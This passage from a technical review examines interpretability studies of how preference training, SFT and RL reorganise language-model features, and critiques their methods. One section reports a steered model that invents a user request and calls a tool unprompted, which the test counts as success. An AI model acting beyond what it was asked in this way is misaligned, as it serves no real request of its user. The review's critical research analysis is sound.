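*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* makes this last kind of comparison. It applies six alignment methods to Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning. DPO, SimPO and ORPO train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while KTO trains on answers individually labelled good or bad.

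The "base" models in this study are public instruct checkpoints, which had already been through alignment training. The results therefore show the effect of more preference training on an assistant, not of turning a base model into one. The added training was light, with only small adjustments to the attention weights.

For each of the 18 combinations, the study trained a crosscoder near the layer where a linear probe best separated preferred from rejected answers. It then sorted features by the aligned model's norm share, $\rho$, and the angle between each feature's directions in the two models. Features were classed as base-only, aligned-only or shared, and shared features as preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected. These classes capture changes in a feature's direction or strength, but not changes in what activates it or how later layers use it.

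Under every method, the base and aligned models shared most features, and KTO and ORPO had the largest shared groups. The paper associates DPO with rotated features and ORPO with weakened ones, while PPO and SimPO changed little. Among the model families, Qwen had the most aligned-only features, and SmolLM preserved its original features best. The table gives the probe's accuracy for Llama and Llama's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

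| Method | Best layer for the probe | Probe accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct checkpoint) | 11 | 84% | 6.33 |
| PPO | 11 | 85% | 6.23 |
| SimPO | 11 | 85% | 6.62 |
| GRPO | 13 | 95% | 6.36 |
| KTO | 24 | 96% | 6.31 |
| DPO | 13 | 80% | 6.45 |
| ORPO | 25 | 79% | 2.12 |

The paper concludes that the methods reorganise models in different ways. This is plausible, but layer depth and learning rate also differed between methods. The crosscoders for KTO and ORPO on Llama cover layers about twice as deep as the others, which may account for some of the contrast. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, which may explain why it damaged Llama so badly.

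The class boundaries are a bigger problem for counting new features. The study fitted them separately for each run, and in 17 of the 18 runs the cut-off for "aligned-only" was $\rho = 0.5$, where the two directions are equally long. A feature whose aligned direction is 1% longer than its base direction would therefore count as aligned-only, and no shared feature in those runs could be classed as amplified. In the other run, ORPO on Llama, the cut-off was 0.78, which requires the aligned direction to be about 3.6 times as long as the base direction. The higher cut-off alone would make more of that run's features count as shared.

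Between 94% and 97% of each crosscoder's features were dead. This left roughly 1,000 live features for Llama. About a fifth of them were active at a time, so each one probably covers a broad mixture of concepts. The paper acknowledges that it includes no causal tests, such as removing features to see whether behaviour changes. Its results are a reason to study each alignment method separately, but they don't show how many features any method added.

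### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) took two true base models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained two versions of each on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught one version to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded the other for correct final answers.

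They then trained a crosscoder with three decoders, for the base, SFT and RL models. Each feature gets a score for each model. For the SFT model it is

$$\mathrm{MAS}_{\text{SFT}}=\frac{\lVert d^{\text{SFT}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{\text{SFT}}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{\text{RL}}\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature equally present in all three models scores one third for each. A feature that both kinds of training added would score about a half for SFT and RL and zero for the base model. Two separate crosscoders could not identify such a feature without a matching step.

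SFT produced many features with high scores, while RL produced few. Crosscoders comparing the base model with one trained model at a time gave the same result. SFT also left more features almost exclusive to the base model, which suggests that it removed or replaced some of the base model's features. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the pairwise experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

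The size of the gap is uncertain. These crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive, and the comparison had no same-model control. SFT's learning rate was 50 times that of RL, so the SFT model may have changed more because its weights moved further. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning written by another large model, and this text probably resembles the SFT model's writing more than the RL model's. Still, it's plausible that SFT adds more features, because it trains a model to produce text it might never have written itself.

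Shi and colleagues also compared checkpoints during training. The 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed largely the same across checkpoints, while the RL model's top 50 kept changing. They interpret this as RL continually reorganising its features. A simpler explanation is that RL had few clearly exclusive features, so small random differences determined which ones ranked highest.

### Testing features that help reinforcement learning generalise

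The RL models also improved on questions outside mathematics. To find out why, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these questions and kept those that appeared in all five test sets. This left 50 features for Qwen3 4B and 16 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models made those models answer more of the selected questions correctly. The table shows how many they got right, including on two test sets that weren't used to choose the features. The last column is the share that random guessing would get right.

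| Test set | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 36% | 13% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| HeadQA | 21% | 14% | 20–25% |
| SciQ | 38% | 56% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33% | 40% | about 25% |
| LogiQA (new) | 23% | 24% | 25% |
| PIQA (new) | 28% | 33% | 50% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and that RL strengthened the features that activate it. The SciQ and ARC results support this. But the base models got every selected question wrong, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise their scores. On the two new test sets, the gains are no larger than guessing would produce. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would be a useful control.

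Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Before RL, Qwen3 4B scored 20% on the full CommonsenseQA, the same as guessing among five options, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 78%. Qwen3 4B probably had more relevant knowledge than its score suggests.

### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff and colleagues tested the idea that base models already know how to reason and that training mainly teaches them when to use each kind of reasoning step. They tried to rebuild a reasoning model's abilities from its base model:

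1. A dictionary of 5 to 15 features sorts the reasoning model's sentences into types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each type, training finds a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.
3. The base model then writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two would choose different tokens, the reasoning model's features determine which vector to add.

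They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models this steering closed on three sets of mathematics problems. For four models trained with RL alone, steering only 5% to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap on average. Steering closed about 11% for the other five models, four of which had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning and one of which was trained with SFT and then RL. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

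| Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| SFT only | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| SFT, then RL | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% |

The controls suggest that the vectors were specific to the type of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues ran these controls on two of the RL pairs, where the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing a type at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

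This is good evidence that the base models' later layers can already carry out much of the reasoning that RL models use. It is weaker evidence that the base models use these directions themselves, because training may have found directions that work but never occur naturally. A researcher could check whether the base models' activations ever point along them on ordinary text.

The result also does not explain how RL teaches a model when to reason. In the experiment, the reasoning model determined this, possibly using new features.

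The low figure for SFT could mean that SFT adds new kinds of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues favour this explanation but acknowledge that their method may have failed to find suitable vectors. Larger SFT models recovered more of the gap than smaller ones, which fits the idea that larger base models already know more of what SFT teaches.

### Measuring changes in computation

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied another SFT-trained reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its base model. Their method measures changes in how layers process activations, which comparing directions at one layer cannot do. At each layer, they kept the base model's MLP and trained a sparse network $T$ to supply what was missing:

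$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{aligned}}(h)\approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h)+T(h).$$

Each feature of $T$ represents part of the change in computation. The rest of the network, including attention, came from the reasoning model. Without $T$, the combined network's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Adding $T$ reduced this to 9–14%, with at most ten features active per token on average.

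A language model sorted the features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, such as ones for punctuation, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only about 9% seemed directly related to reasoning behaviour.

Hu and colleagues then traced what makes the model write hesitation words such as "wait". About 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total, were responsible, and they relied heavily on computation that the base model already performed. Removing them cut the length of responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. So even after SFT, a conspicuous new behaviour can depend on a fairly small addition to what the base model already computes.

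However, this method can't show whether the added features are new. Hu and colleagues note that a feature of $T$ could represent a new computation or an old one whose output has rotated or changed in size.

### Tool use and a single feature

RL can also teach behaviour that a base model almost never shows, such as the tool use that Shportko and colleagues traced to a single reserved feature. Multiplying that feature's strength by 32 raised correct tool choices by 65 points. Single features had large effects at seven of the nine layers they tested, so the result does not depend on choosing a particular layer.

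The feature responds mainly to the markers that surround a tool call and its response. In one example, the prompt listed seven functions but contained no request. Before the researchers amplified the feature, the model asked what the user wanted. Afterward, the model made up a request to split a list and called the right function for it. The test counted this as a success because it only checks whether the model calls one of the listed tools, so the score measures a tendency to call tools more than an ability to use them well.

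Other changes also affect the score. Even without any steering, replacing the RL model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised it from 19% to 50% on average. Amplifying random features of the RL model would therefore be a useful control. Shportko and colleagues amplified features reserved for the base model and found no effect, but by design these features cannot affect the RL model.

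The feature does not seem to be all that RL taught the model. Amplifying 38 shared features raised the score by 62.5 points, almost as much as amplifying the single reserved feature did. The researchers never removed the reserved feature, so it's unclear whether the RL model depends on it. They also do not claim that the base model lacked the ability to use tools, since they did not search for a prompt that would bring it out.

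The base model never produced the required format, even when the crosscoders led it to choose a correct tool, so the format may be a better candidate for something new. Many of Gemma's chat-only features also respond mainly to format markers. New features may be most common where training introduces symbols and layouts that are rare in pretraining text.

### Reusing old features and creating new ones

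Alignment training likely reuses most of what a base model has, because it is short compared with pretraining and strengthening an existing feature probably takes less change than building one. RL can also only reward outputs that the model already produces at least occasionally. The steering results for RL models are the best evidence for this view, and the hesitation results suggest that it applies to some behaviour learned through SFT too. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment also supports it, since the directions that controlled the harmful behaviour existed before the harmful training.

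The evidence for new features is strongest when training requires something that pretraining rarely did, such as following a new format or imitating another model's reasoning. Shi and colleagues found many more model-specific features after SFT than after RL, and steering the base model recovered little of what SFT had taught. Both results could have other explanations, but they come from different methods and both suggest that SFT adds features. Feature 70149 is a more specific example because its direction is mostly missing from the base model on the requests that activate it.

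The two views are compatible because a model could reuse its old mechanisms for reasoning or refusing while learning a few new features that control when those mechanisms activate. Feature 70149 might be one of these, responding to many kinds of harmful request and triggering a refusal that the base model could already write.

Venhoff and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help explain alignment training. Refusals would be a natural test. A researcher could train a steering vector for refusals in base Gemma 2 2B and add it whenever feature 70149 is active in the chat model. If the base model then refused much as the chat model does, alignment training would mainly have taught the model when to refuse. If it did not, even after a thorough search for a better vector, alignment training probably also changed how the model refuses.
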